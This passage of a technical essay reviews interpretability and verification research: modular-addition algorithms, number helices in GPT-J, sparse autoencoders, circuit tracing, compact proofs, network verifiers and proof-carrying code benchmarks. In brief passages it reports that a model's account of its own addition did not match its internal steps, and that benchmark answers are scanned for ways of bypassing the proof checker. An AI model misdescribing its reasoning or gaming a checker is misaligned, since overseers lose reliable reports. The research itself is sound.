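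The line for *a* + *b* points at the angle θ(*a* + *b*)/2, so the network still has to double an angle. It can do this without multiplying, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is never more than about 0.17 away from cos 2*t*. Absolute values are easy for a network that can turn negatives into zero, since |*x*| = *R*(*x*) + *R*(−*x*). The trained network uses a longer version of this approximation. The score for each answer *c* comes to about

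|cos(θ(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos θ(*a* + *b* − *c*)

The pizza algorithm's score is the clock algorithm's score multiplied by the distance from the circle's centre to the midpoint of the two inputs. On a clock face, that distance is 0.97 for 12 and 1, 0.26 for 10 and 3, and zero for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so the pizza algorithm can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. With 59 numbers on the circle, no two are exactly opposite, but many pairs come close. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of the network's six circles, it got 32.8% of answers right. It got 91.4% with three circles (99.7% according to a footnote) and 100% with all six.

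The extra factor also shows which algorithm a network uses. Keeping only one circle at a time, the researchers compared the network's scores for every combination of *a*, *b* and *c* with the scores each formula predicts. The pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variation and the clock formula only about 75%. The network's answers alone couldn't distinguish the two algorithms, because both formulas give the same answer the highest score.

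### What several algorithms for one task mean for extraction

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks whose attention lay between equal and fully learned. Networks with attention closer to equal tended to learn the pizza algorithm, and those with attention closer to fully learned tended to learn the clock. Wider networks needed attention closer to fully learned before they used the clock. Some networks seemed to use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

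Most networks did not cleanly implement either algorithm. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles. The shares for networks with two, three and four layers were 10%, 12% and 6%. The others placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later analysis. The two algorithms are well understood, but they describe a minority of the networks that learned this very simple task.

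*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks share a more abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under the theorem, a number that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5 and remainder 2 when divided by 7 must be 23, or differ from 23 by a multiple of 35. The modulus here, 59, is prime, so it has no smaller factors to use in the way that 35 has 5 and 7. Instead, one group of neurons in a pizza network responds to answers spaced about 59/15 (3.93) apart, or roughly every fourth number. Other groups use other spacings, and only the correct answer fits them all.

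Any of these networks can be replaced by `(a + b) % 59`, whichever algorithm it learned, because they all give the correct answer for all 3,481 possible pairs of inputs. But an automatic method has to derive that code from the weights, and each algorithm makes this hard in a different way. For example, MIPS looks for hidden states on a grid, and 59 points evenly spaced around a circle don't lie on one.

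The differences matter more if the network stays in use. A pizza network has less margin for error on nearly opposite pairs, so small changes to its weights might cause errors there that a clock network wouldn't make. An explanation of one network also may not apply to the next, since a modest change in the training set-up can change the algorithm. The algorithm doesn't always change, as Huang and colleagues showed with their ten matching programs.

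### How three language models add

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the clock algorithm in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They tested each model on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

GPT-J stores a list of 4,096 numbers at each position in the text. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that they could approximate the part of this list that represents a number *a* with only nine quantities. These are *a* itself and its coordinates on four circles, which go once around every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A point that goes around a circle while moving steadily forward traces a helix, so they call this a generalized helix. To add 36 and 59, the model would need to combine the parts like this:

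| Part of the helix | 36 | 59 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle of 2 | 0 turns | 1/2 turn | 1/2 turn | The answer is odd |
| Circle of 5 | 1/5 turn | 4/5 turn | Full turn | It is a multiple of 5 |
| Circle of 10 | 6/10 turn | 9/10 turn | 1 1/2 turns | It ends in 5 |
| Circle of 100 | 36/100 turn | 59/100 turn | 95/100 turn | It ends in 95 |
| Straight line | 36 | 59 | 95 | It is about 95 |

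The straight line would be enough for addition if GPT-J stored numbers on it precisely. A line fits the model's representations of numbers very well, but when the researchers added numbers along it, they got less than 20% of the sums below 100 right, while GPT-J itself gets more than 80% right. They suggest that the circles make up for this imprecision.

To test whether the model uses the helix, researchers ran the model on one sum and saved its internal state at the first number. They then ran it on a sum with a different first number, replaced the state there with the saved one, and measured how much the score of the first sum's answer rose. At the best layer, the saved state raised the score by 8.34 and the nine-number helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. The nine directions in which the states vary most gave 6.13, and a polynomial with the same number of terms gave 3.09. Fitting the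 helix to the numbers in shuffled order removed the effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data.

The helix works less well for other tasks. It outperformed the nine-direction comparison on subtracting 23 and telling odd from even, but did worse on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5, and solving a simple equation. The model must also represent numbers in other ways.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position. Feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for possible answers. Twenty of the 448 attention heads provide 84% of the heads' combined effect. When the researchers kept 1% of the neurons and fixed the rest at their average values, the model still got 80% of the test problems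 right. Replacing these neurons' inputs with formulas based on the helix gave about 75% of the performance of the real inputs.

The researchers acknowledge that they know which layers turn two helices into one, but not how. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities, but they couldn't find that calculation in the network. This step distinguishes the clock from the pizza, which also produces a circle for the sum. The evidence that these models add by using circles is therefore good, but it doesn't show that they use the clock in particular. For Llama, the most accurate of the three, the helix for the sum explained less, and the researchers think it probably uses a modified method.

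Even so, the explanation helped find the source of GPT-J's errors. When GPT-J gives a wrong number, it is 10 too low 46% of the time and 10 too high 28% of the time. The researchers trace these mistakes to the last step, where the scores rise and fall with a period of ten. The numbers 10 above and below the right answer therefore also score highly, and a general bias toward small numbers favours the lower one. Forgetting to carry does not seem to be the cause, because sums that need a carry were no more common among the answers that were 10 too low.

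### Do sparse autoencoders help?

The researchers could guess which quantities to look for in addition, but they can't for most skills. Single neurons are also hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find the meaningful quantities without researchers having to guess them first. It turns the model's list of internal numbers into a much longer list of "latents", then reconstructs the original list from the latents. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalizes the use of many latents at once, so only a few are active for any word. People or language models then look at the texts that activate a latent and give it a name, such as "mentions of living rooms".

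Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether latents help with a practical job, probing. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers and answers a yes-or-no question about the text, such as whether a newspaper headline ran on the front page. The researchers, who again included Tegmark, collected 113 such tasks. They compared five standard methods that use the internal numbers directly with probes that use the 16 or 128 most relevant latents. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. They did this once with the latent probes among the options and once without.

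With plenty of training data, this procedure chose a latent probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder, since prior knowledge about meaningful concepts should help most when the data are poor. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and randomly labeled up to half of the examples. Latent probes did not meaningfully improve results in any of these cases, and they often did worse than a baseline when the test texts differed in style or language from the training texts.

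An earlier Anthropic study found a small advantage for latents, using a single dataset and information from every word in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this approach made latents look better than they were. Probes that used only the last word's latents beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Pooling latents over all words raised that share to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use all words.

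The researchers note that probing is an indirect test. Even a perfect list of the model's concepts might not help much if an ordinary classifier can already find the answer. Two details matter more for using latents as variables in an extracted program. The "living rooms" latent almost perfectly separated English sentences containing the phrase from those without it, scoring 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64, so it detects the English phrase rather than the idea of a living room. Another latent was nearly perfect at picking out places in Italy, but its automatic label described it as responding to the names of researchers.

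### Anthropic's accounts of larger models

In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on tracing the steps a language model takes to reach an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward networks using features that are easier to name. Replacing those networks with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer model, the largest version used 10 million features and chose the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that were easy for the original or that it got wrong, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

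To study a single prompt, the researchers add a correction wherever the features fall short and copy the attention patterns from the original model. The output then matches the original exactly, but only because of the corrections, so the researchers measure how much of the answer depends on them. In a sample prompt, features accounted for 80% of the influence by a measure that gives partial credit, and 61% by one that counts only influence traced all the way from input to output. A diagram small enough to read captures less of the influence. For one prompt about an acronym, a diagram with 236 parts scored 0.87 on the partial-credit measure, and one with 27 parts scored 0.58.

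The method also doesn't explain why the model attends to one word rather than another. In an example about opposites, an important step worked by changing the attention pattern, so it doesn't appear in the diagram. The programs that Hayes and colleagues wrote for attention heads are meant to predict these patterns, so the two approaches could in principle complement each other.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They report that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes capture only a small fraction of what the model does. In one successful case, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers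 replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento".

Ameisen and colleagues also studied how a model adds 36 + 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92, while another uses a memorized table to find that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95. This broadly agrees with the helix, in which the circle of 10 tracks the last digit and other parts track the rough size. But Ameisen and colleagues also found features that the circles can't describe, such as one for numbers that start with 95, which they take as a sign that the helix is incomplete. The two teams also studied different models, which may add in different ways.

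When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. Nothing in the diagram matched that description. This is a problem for one reading of Tegmark's extractable-knowledge conjecture, because what a model writes down may come from its training text and not from its own workings. Training text can supply a working method for addition, but not for a skill that no text explains.

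### What a partial explanation is worth

These studies measure completeness in such different ways that their percentages can't be ranked:

| Explanation | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza formula, small network | Variation in scores explained, one circle at a time | 99% |
| Helix for a number in GPT-J | Effect of the real internal state that the formula reproduces | 86% |
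| Formulas for GPT-J's key neurons | Performance compared with the real values | About 75% |
| Replacement for an 18-layer model | Same next word on selected prompts | 50% |
| Diagrams for Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts that gave satisfying insight | About 25% |

All five are averages or counts over typical inputs, not guarantees. Deleting parts of a model to see which ones matter can also mislead, since Lad found that language models stay accurate after whole layers are removed or swapped.

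A replacement program has to do everything the network does, and small mismatches add up over a long text. If a program chose the same next word as the model 99% of the time, it would reproduce 100 words exactly only 37% of the time. One could use code for the parts people understand and keep the network for the rest, but a proof would then cover only the code.

The gap in the helix account of how GPT-J does addition would be easy to fill, because people already know what the missing step should compute. The code `a + b` even adds more accurately than GPT-J does. But for a skill that nobody can program, the missing step might be what people wanted to extract.

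Even for addition, computing the sum may be the easy part. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active in academic references. A citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* activates it just before the year, because the year before the journal's founding was 1959 and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they swapped in the feature for adding two 9s, the model wrote 1998. A program that replaced this ability would have to recognise that a citation requires addition and work out which numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues say that explaining how the model does this is a challenge for future work.

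Partial explanations are more useful for finding faults. Researchers used them to locate the source of GPT-J's off-by-ten errors, and can look for signs of deception in the same way. Anthropic (2025) has released its tracing tools for models with public weights, so outsiders can search too. But Lindsey and colleagues say that a search that finds nothing would only slightly reduce the suspicion that a model is dangerous, because their method could easily miss the problem. A partial explanation can be more useful in a proof about the network itself, provided that the proof also bounds the effect of everything the explanation leaves out.

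## Proofs about trained networks themselves

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues wrote proofs about the outputs of small transformers without first converting the networks to code. Tegmark and Omohundro had chosen not to pursue this approach for language models.

### A transformer that finds the largest number

Each network is trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. It has one layer, with a single attention head and no feed-forward part. It has 8,320 weights, about nine times as many as the largest network from which MIPS extracted a program. The researchers trained 151 of these networks from different random starting weights, and on average the networks got 99.92% of all possible lists right.

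The researchers worked out how one network does this and then confirmed that the others work the same way. The attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size, and raising a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4. The head then copies each number into the output in proportion to the attention it receives. Given 41, 40, 40, 40, it puts about 53% of its attention on the 41 and 47% on the three 40s together, so the network outputs 41. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about one random list in 7,000 consists entirely of numbers that small.

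The theorem for each network is that its accuracy over all 16,777,216 possible lists is at least some figure *b*. A short program calculates *b* from the weights, and a mathematical argument shows that the program's result never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The argument is the same for every network, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

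### Checking every list, or using the structure

With a vocabulary of *d* tokens, there are *d*^*k* lists of *k* tokens. If the vocabulary has 64 tokens, a computer can run a small network on all 64^4 lists of four tokens, but there are about 10^18 lists of ten.

An idealized version of the network shows how structure helps. Suppose it gives each token *t* a positive weight *w*(*t*) and answers with the token whose copies have the largest total weight. Let *t* be the largest number in a list. It occurs at least once, so its total is at least *w*(*t*). A smaller number *u* occurs at most *k* − 1 times, so its total is at most (*k* − 1) × *w*(*u*). The network is therefore right on every list if

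*w*(*t*) > (*k* − 1) × *w*(*t* − 1) for every *t* from 1 to *d* − 1

This condition also makes the weights rise with *t*, so the number just below the largest always comes closest to outweighing it. Checking the condition takes *d* − 1 comparisons, which is 63 for 64 tokens, whether the lists have four items or ten. With four items, the weight has to more than triple at each step, so a factor of 3.4 is enough.

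If one step falls short, so that *w*(41) is only 2.9 times *w*(40), the short proof no longer covers lists whose largest number is 41. These 285,935 lists make up 1.7% of the total, so the proof guarantees an accuracy of only 98.3%. The network actually fails on just four lists, the ones with a single 41 and three 40s. A longer proof could show that only those four fail by comparing every pair of tokens for every possible number of copies, which takes about 6,000 comparisons.

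### How much accuracy the shorter proofs give up

The trained networks only approximate this explanation, because they copy some numbers more strongly than others and their other parts add small amounts to every score. Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies that use the explanation to different degrees.

One strategy is to run the network on every list, without using the explanation. A much shorter proof checks only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. The last number matters because the network computes its answer at the last position. The researchers proved that if a network is right on every simplified list built from a given list, it is also right on the given list. For the list 10, 25, 41, 30, the simplified lists are made from 41, 30 and 10, or from 41, 30 and 25. There are about 64^3 combinations, and for each one the proof assumes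 the least favourable order.

The remaining 100 strategies avoid looping over three numbers at once by bounding parts of the calculation separately and assuming that the worst cases coincide. This can make the overall bound much less accurate. For example, suppose one part contributes *y* and another contributes −*y* plus a small variation, with *y* between 0 and 10. The two nearly cancel, but bounding them separately only shows that their total is at least about −10. Gross and colleagues avoid some of this loss of accuracy by first moving the average effect of *y* from one part to the other, so that only the small variation is left to bound.

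These are the average results for the 151 networks:

| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2^47 (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Bound the parts separately, moving averages first | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Bound the parts separately, without moving averages | 2^21 (2 million) | 34.9% |

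Using a little of the network's structure makes the proof four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points.

These guarantees cover only average accuracy. A guarantee of 95.3% doesn't show which lists the model might get wrong, and it assumes that every list is equally likely. Gross and colleagues note that the same form of theorem works for other measures of performance and other distributions of inputs. But someone attacking a system chooses the inputs, so a bound on average accuracy would give little protection.

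### Evidence that understanding shortens proofs

Gross and colleagues measured how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the free quantities it has to treat as unknown. Running the model on every list leaves about a billion, the three-number strategy about 16,000, and the shortest proofs between 4,000 and 8,000. Proofs that left less unexplained tended to be shorter, partly because a proof with more unknowns necessarily has more to check.

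A comparison between networks is more convincing. Some of the short strategies assume that attention scores depend only on the number receiving attention, which is close to true in all 151 networks. The proof was about the same length for every network, but it gave tighter bounds where the assumption fitted better. In the strategy with the clearest trend, how well the assumption fitted accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

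This makes proofs a useful test of explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them because they measure accuracy and simplicity together. Researchers can make a poor explanation look good by choosing a lenient score, but in a proof it produces a weak theorem. The theorem is still true, because the mathematical argument holds for any weights.

The experiment covered only a task that takes five lines of Python, and people worked out the explanation and designed the proof strategies. The researchers couldn't find a much shorter way to handle the copying step, and they say the proofs didn't lead to any qualitatively new insight into the networks.

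### Why small unexplained errors add up

A trained network never matches its explanation exactly. When nobody knows how the unexplained parts interact, anyone writing a proof has to assume that they combine in the most harmful way.

Suppose a calculation multiplies a list of 32 numbers, each between −1 and 1, by four 32-by-32 tables in turn, where every table entry is 1 or −1 at random. A proof that tracks only the size of each number has to allow for results as large as 32 after the first table, since all 32 terms might have the same sign, and 32^4, about a million, after the fourth. But the signs mostly cancel, and a typical final result is about 1,000. Multiplying the four tables together first would reveal the cancellation, but the short proof was meant to avoid that work. The tables also can't be combined this way when a nonlinear step, such as turning negatives into zero, comes between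 them.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with a single attention head. Four tables of weights combine to give its attention scores. One simple pattern in the combined table is about 620 times as strong as the next, so replacing the table with that pattern causes little error. But when they simplified each of the four tables separately, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy guarantee useless.

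They suspect that such errors often cancel for reasons that have no short explanation, in which case better interpretability tools wouldn't solve the problem. They suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens. Such an estimate might describe a network's ordinary behaviour well, but it would no longer be a proof, and an attacker could search for the rare inputs on which the errors add up instead of cancelling.

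Follow-up studies have mostly tried to explain more of each network. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) examines the feed-forward part of networks that learned modular addition. Zhong and colleagues had described this part by running it on every input, which takes no fewer steps than the network itself and becomes impractical for larger inputs. The newer paper treats it as numerical integration, which finds an area by adding up thin slices. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied compact proofs to their explanation of networks that learn a wider family of operations that includes modular addition.

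*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how, in principle, to build a compact proof from the features that a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, finds in a model. The obstacle is that several features can feed the same neuron. If one feature contributes 2 and another −3, the neuron's input is −1 and its output is 0. A proof that followed each feature separately would add outputs of 2 and 0 and predict 2. The paper defines a measure of this error, which could help researchers find features that interfere less, but the proof would still have to bound the remaining interference.

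### Proving that part of a network matches the whole

Researchers often explain a behaviour by finding a circuit, a subset of the network's parts that is enough to produce it. They usually test a circuit on sample inputs while holding the other parts at fixed values. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead uses a network verifier, a program that tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a region.

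The researchers connect the network and a copy of the circuit to the same input, forming one larger network. They then use the verifier to try to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount for any image close to a given one. A related check lets the parts outside the circuit take any values they could reach over a region of inputs, rather than fixing them at zero or an average, and requires the circuit to still agree with the network.

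The algorithm starts with the whole network and tries removing one part at a time, keeping each removal that the verifier approves. The researchers tested it on image classifiers against the same procedure using sampled inputs. Circuit sizes are counted in neurons for the handwritten-digit task and in image filters for the other three.

| Task | Circuit size, sampled | Circuit size, proved | Sampled circuits that held over the region |
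|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% |

The proved circuits held in every case and were only slightly larger. For CIFAR-10, finding a proved circuit took about 50 minutes on average, while finding a circuit by sampling took a quarter of a second. The low scores in the last column are a reason for caution about circuits in general, because many that passed on the samples failed on inputs very close to them.

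Hadad and colleagues also examined what it means for a circuit to be as small as possible. One of their examples has six parts, and combining all of them with exclusive or gives the input *x*₂. The first part is *x*₂, and the second and third are both *x*₁. These three parts form a correct circuit because the two copies of *x*₁ cancel. Removing any one part breaks the circuit, but it could still be smaller, because removing both copies of *x*₁ leaves a correct circuit with one part. Adding a part can also break a correct circuit, as when the second part is added to the first. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, adding parts can't break a circuit if being correct means passing both of their checks. Their procedure, which removes parts one at a time, then ends with a circuit from which no group of parts can be removed without breaking it.

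The image networks in these experiments use designs from earlier verification competitions, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

### What network verifiers can prove

Verifiers such as the one Hadad and colleagues used calculate limits on every number inside a network, layer by layer, without needing an explanation of the network. Suppose *x* is between −1 and 1, and a network computes *R*(*x*) + *R*(−*x*), where *R* replaces negative numbers with zero. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2. That limit is too loose to prove that the output stays below 1.5, so the verifier splits the problem into cases. When *x* is positive the second term is 0, and when *x* is negative the first term is 0, so the output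 is at most 1 either way. Splitting always works in principle for networks built from *R*, but the number of cases can double with every neuron.

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that 13 tools took part. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Most problems had a time limit of a few minutes or less.

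Many of the problems are to determine whether a network is locally robust, meaning that no small change to the pixels of a given image it classifies correctly could alter its answer. For the competition's two vision transformers, each colour value can change by one step on a scale of 255. The proposers made these transformers shallow and narrow so that tools could handle them, and replaced layer normalisation with something easier to verify. The resulting networks classify only about 60% of images correctly.

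A proof of local robustness doesn't show that the answer is right, and it covers only the neighbourhood of one image. Some competition problems go further. In one set, networks advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision, and the properties cover whole ranges of flight conditions. These networks have five inputs and 300 neurons. In another set, the task is to determine whether a network that certifies the safety of a control system is correct in every state within set limits, but those networks have at most 4,000 parameters and six inputs.

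The competition covers language through two small sentence classifiers, each with about 4,000 parameters. One recognises people asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an encoding. The verifier then checks that the classifier gives the same answer for every point in a box around the encodings of reworded versions of the sentence. The proof doesn't cover the language model, so a rewording whose encoding falls outside the box could still get a different answer.

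The verdicts also depend on trusting the verifier, because most tools report that a property holds without producing a proof that an independent checker could confirm. The organisers describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal. In the main track, they recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for the fourth-placed tool and one for the winner. Two researchers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8, and it settled 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. That is impressive for AI-written software, but it is still evidence from testing, which the proof-carrying approach is meant to avoid relying on.

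### The distance to a frontier model

Tegmark's round figure for a large language model was a trillion parameters, and Mistral Large 4, a model with public weights, reportedly has about that many. A figure twice or half as large would make little difference to this comparison:

| Network | Parameters | A trillion is larger by a factor of | Property in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer for the largest of four numbers | 8,320 | 120 million | Average accuracy over all inputs |
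| Competition's vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | At least 13 million | One image's label after a tiny change |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 7,200 | One image's label after changes to between one and all of its pixel values |

Methods that provide less than a strict proof can handle some language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a way to check whether GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, predicts the same next word when its input representation shifts slightly. The method estimates how far the output can move and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. A factor of 1.5 produced some false guarantees. A factor of 2 produced none in 150 checks on GPT-2, which covered 50 samples at three sizes of shift, or in 300 checks on a smaller model, BERT-tiny. But at one size of shift it cut the share of guaranteed cases from 54% to 40%. The safety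 factor is supported by tests rather than a proof, and finding no failures in 50 GPT-2 samples is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. One family of networks in the competition has up to 67 million parameters, most of them zero, but only two inputs, so a tool can cover every input by dividing a square into small pieces. Another family has only 100 to 35,000 parameters but encodes logic puzzles of a kind that can take exponentially long to solve. A third benchmark uses networks rewritten to be harder to verify while computing exactly the same function. Training also affects how much can be proved. One image classifier, trained to be easy to verify, got 83.5% of test images right, and α,β-CROWN could guarantee for 66.0% that small changes to the image would not change the answer. A wider version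 got 85.4% right, but the guaranteed share fell to 60.3%.

For a language model, the number of possible inputs is a bigger obstacle than the number of weights. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^47 possible prompts of just ten tokens. A proof that uses the model's structure could avoid checking each prompt, and its length might be manageable. The shortest proofs for the four-number networks took about 250 operations per weight. At that rate, a proof for a trillion-parameter model would need less than twice as many operations as Gross and colleagues used to run one tiny network on every list. The number of operations wouldn't grow in exactly this way, but the difficulty is getting a useful bound when so much of the model is unexplained, and stating a property worth proving, rather than the amount of computation.

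Tegmark and Omohundro were therefore right to set this approach aside for today's language models, but not for every network. A network with five inputs that advises pilots can be verified as it stands, and converting it to code first would add work. Proofs about larger networks are hard because they require understanding the network, and extracting code requires that too. Extraction discards whatever remains unexplained, whereas a proof about the network has to bound its effect. Discarding it makes the proof much easier but may remove some of the model's abilities.

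## Benchmarks of AI-written code that comes with proofs

Someone with a specification can ask an AI to write the program and its proof directly, without needing to understand a network. The MIT group's verification work has moved in this direction since 2024, first with two benchmarks and then with two master's theses that Tegmark supervised in 2026.

### DafnyBench and the missing hints

DafnyBench, which Chloe Loughridge, Tegmark and others released in 2024, tests only whether a model can complete a proof. It contains 782 Dafny programs collected from earlier benchmarks and public GitHub code. Each program includes its specification and working code but lacks the hints that Dafny needs to complete the proof, and the model has to supply them. In the `Largest` method shown earlier, the model would see everything except the three `invariant` lines. Writing such hints was much of the work that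 Michaud and colleagues did by hand for the binary adder that MIPS extracted.

In June 2024, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, completed 68% of the programs. Bursuc and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 and reported a rise to 96%, but that figure counts a program as complete if any of seven models completed it. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.1, completed 89%, which is the fair comparison with 68%. That still cuts the share of failures from about a third to a ninth. Some of the gain may come from easier conditions, since the 2025 test doubled the maximum answer length and let a model try again if it ran out of space.

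### How the vericoding benchmark works

Bursuc and colleagues then removed the code as well as the hints, which turned the task into vericoding. The name plays on "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and accepts whatever the AI writes.

The benchmark has 12,504 specifications, of which 7,141 are in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus. Bursuc and colleagues took most of them from existing collections, including DafnyBench, and deleted the programs and proofs. For others, a language model wrote formal specifications from Python exercises or from the documentation for NumPy, a library of mathematical functions. Models also translated specifications from one language to another, and a model compared each translation with the original. After discarding files that didn't compile or failed other checks, the researchers had 10,868 tasks.

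There are far fewer distinct problems than tasks. Many tasks are the same problem in three languages, and an automatic comparison marked 42% of the Dafny tasks taken from DafnyBench as near-duplicates.

Each attempt at a task follows the same steps:

1. The model receives a file containing the specification, with gaps for the program, the proof and any helper functions.
2. A script puts the model's answers into the original file, so that the model can't edit the specification, and searches them for known ways of bypassing the checker.
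3. Dafny, Verus or Lean checks the completed file.
4. If anything fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again.

A model had five attempts at each task, or ten for BigNum, a set of difficult problems about arithmetic with large numbers. On the `Largest` task, a model might write the right loop but leave out the invariant that `best` is in the list. Dafny would report that it couldn't prove the first `ensures` line, and the model could add the invariant on its second attempt.

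### What 82%, 44% and 27% mean

The three success rates that Bursuc and colleagues put in their summary are also pooled, this time over nine models:

| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

Pooling makes more sense here than for ordinary code, because a user can run all nine models and keep any answer that the proof checker accepts. With ordinary code, someone would still have to work out which of the nine programs is correct. But running all nine models costs about nine times as much as running one, and the pooled figure doesn't measure what any one model can do.

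The Lean figure leaves out 4,006 tasks from the FVAPPS collection because their specifications were weaker and easier to satisfy with trivial programs. The nine models together solved 41.8% of these tasks. Including them would have raised the Lean rate to about 36%, so leaving them out was the cautious choice.

Dafny was easiest partly because its integers have no upper limit and an automatic solver does most of the proving. Verus programs use Rust's number types, which can overflow, so the proof must also show that no calculation exceeds the limit. Bursuc and colleagues think the models did worst in Lean because the Lean they were trained on was mostly mathematics, not programs. The rates therefore reflect the languages and the training data as much as the difficulty of the problems.

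In all three languages, the models usually wrote a plausible program easily but had difficulty proving it correct. This may be why English descriptions of the tasks made no significant difference. On 157 Dafny tasks, the models together solved 87.3% without descriptions and 86.6% with them.

### Adding two numbers held as bits

One of the BigNum tasks is to add two numbers given as lists of bits, lowest digit first. This is what the MIPS adder does, but without the limit of ten digits. Slightly rewritten, the Dafny specification is:

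```dafny
ghost function Value(bits: seq<int>): int {
  if bits == [] then 0 else bits[0] + 2 * Value(bits[1..])
}
predicate IsBits(bits: seq<int>) {
  forall d :: d in bits ==> d == 0 || d == 1
}
method Add(a: seq<int>, b: seq<int>) returns (sum: seq<int>)
  requires IsBits(a) && IsBits(b)
  ensures IsBits(sum)
  ensures Value(sum) == Value(a) + Value(b)
```

`Value` gives the number that a list of bits stands for. The value of 1, 1 is 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, and the value of 0, 0, 1 is 0 + 2 × (0 + 2 × 1) = 4. The last line requires the answer's value to equal the sum of the two input values.

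Adding digit by digit and carrying meets this specification, and the proof is short. Suppose the first digits are *x* and *y* and the carry coming in is *c*. The program outputs a digit *d* and passes on a carry *e*, chosen so that *d* + 2*e* = *x* + *y* + *c*. Let *A* and *B* be the values of the remaining digits. If the program adds the shorter lists correctly, the rest of its output has the value *A* + *B* + *e*, so the whole output has the value

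*d* + 2(*A* + *B* + *e*) = (*x* + 2*A*) + (*y* + 2*B*) + *c*

which is the value of the first number plus the value of the second plus the carry. When one list runs out, the program treats its missing digits as 0, and when both run out, it writes down the last carry. The first carry is 0, so by induction the program is correct for lists of any length. This is a stronger result than the theorem about the MIPS adder, which drops any carry out of the tenth digit.

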